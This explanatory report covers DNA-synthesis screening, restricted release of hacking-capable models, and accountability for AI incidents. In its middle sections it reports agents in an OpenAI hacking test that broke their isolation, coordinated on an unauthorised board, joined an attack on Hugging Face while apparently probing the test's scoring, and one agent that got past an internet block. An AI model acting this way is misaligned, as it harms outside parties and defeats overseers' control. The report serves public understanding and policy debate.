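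Later tests supported some of his doubts. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which they had disguised with simple tricks. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, which suggests that screening can keep improving where companies use it.

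Many companies that sell synthetic DNA have no duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A 2024 American framework applied only to buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A screening rule for every supplier would cost little and intrude on few people, since most customers never order a listed sequence. But the records would reveal what researchers are working on, which companies regard as secret.

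Restricted release applies a similar idea to AI by letting chosen defenders use a model before attackers can. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI with its Daybreak programme. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws. Taylor thought Anthropic might have overstated the model's abilities, citing independent tests in which Mythos was only marginally better than its rivals. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests.

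The partners' head start is short. If AISI is right about how quickly open-weight models catch up, a model comparable to April's Mythos Preview could become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. Partners who found and repaired flaws early could still protect everyone who installed the repairs, including people outside the programme.

Nobody has measured how many attacks these restrictions prevented. The FBI's finding that ARTEX users mostly ran cheap Chinese models fits the view that the restrictions kept the best models out of criminals' hands, but it also shows that criminals could manage without them. The restrictions also harm some defenders. A small hospital, or a human rights group whose phones a government is attacking, needs protection as much as a bank does but is less likely to be on the list of approved users. Company executives and, since the summer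 of 2026, White House officials draw up the list, and neither group has to explain a refusal.

### Who answers for a company's mistakes

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, disclosed a break-in. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been putting through a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report appeared on 26 August, alongside findings from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

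METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The public learned a good deal within six weeks, sooner than many official inquiries report. But outside investigators of such incidents depend on the company for the agents' records. After an airliner crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its conclusions whether or not the airline agrees. There was no equivalent for AI incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating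 several AI companies. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its role.

Criminal law also fits the case badly, because the American computer crime statute mostly punishes people who intend to break in, and OpenAI apparently did not intend to. Hugging Face could more plausibly sue for negligence. The August memorandum sets clearer rules for companies that hack on purpose. If their agents strayed, they would have to stop, report it and perhaps forfeit a bond.

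OpenAI's own corrections did not fully work. In August it paused some training for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then suspended most other work in which its most capable models used tools.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the accord, and in October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

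The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" because no court can enforce it. An auditor could still catch the kind of weak isolation that let OpenAI's agents cooperate, if the company gave the auditor enough access and acted on the findings. A company that ignored the accord would mainly risk its reputation and the president's displeasure, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the president's displeasure is a serious risk. But it is a poor substitute for law, because a president can punish a company for refusing to help with surveillance as easily as for failing to contain its agents.
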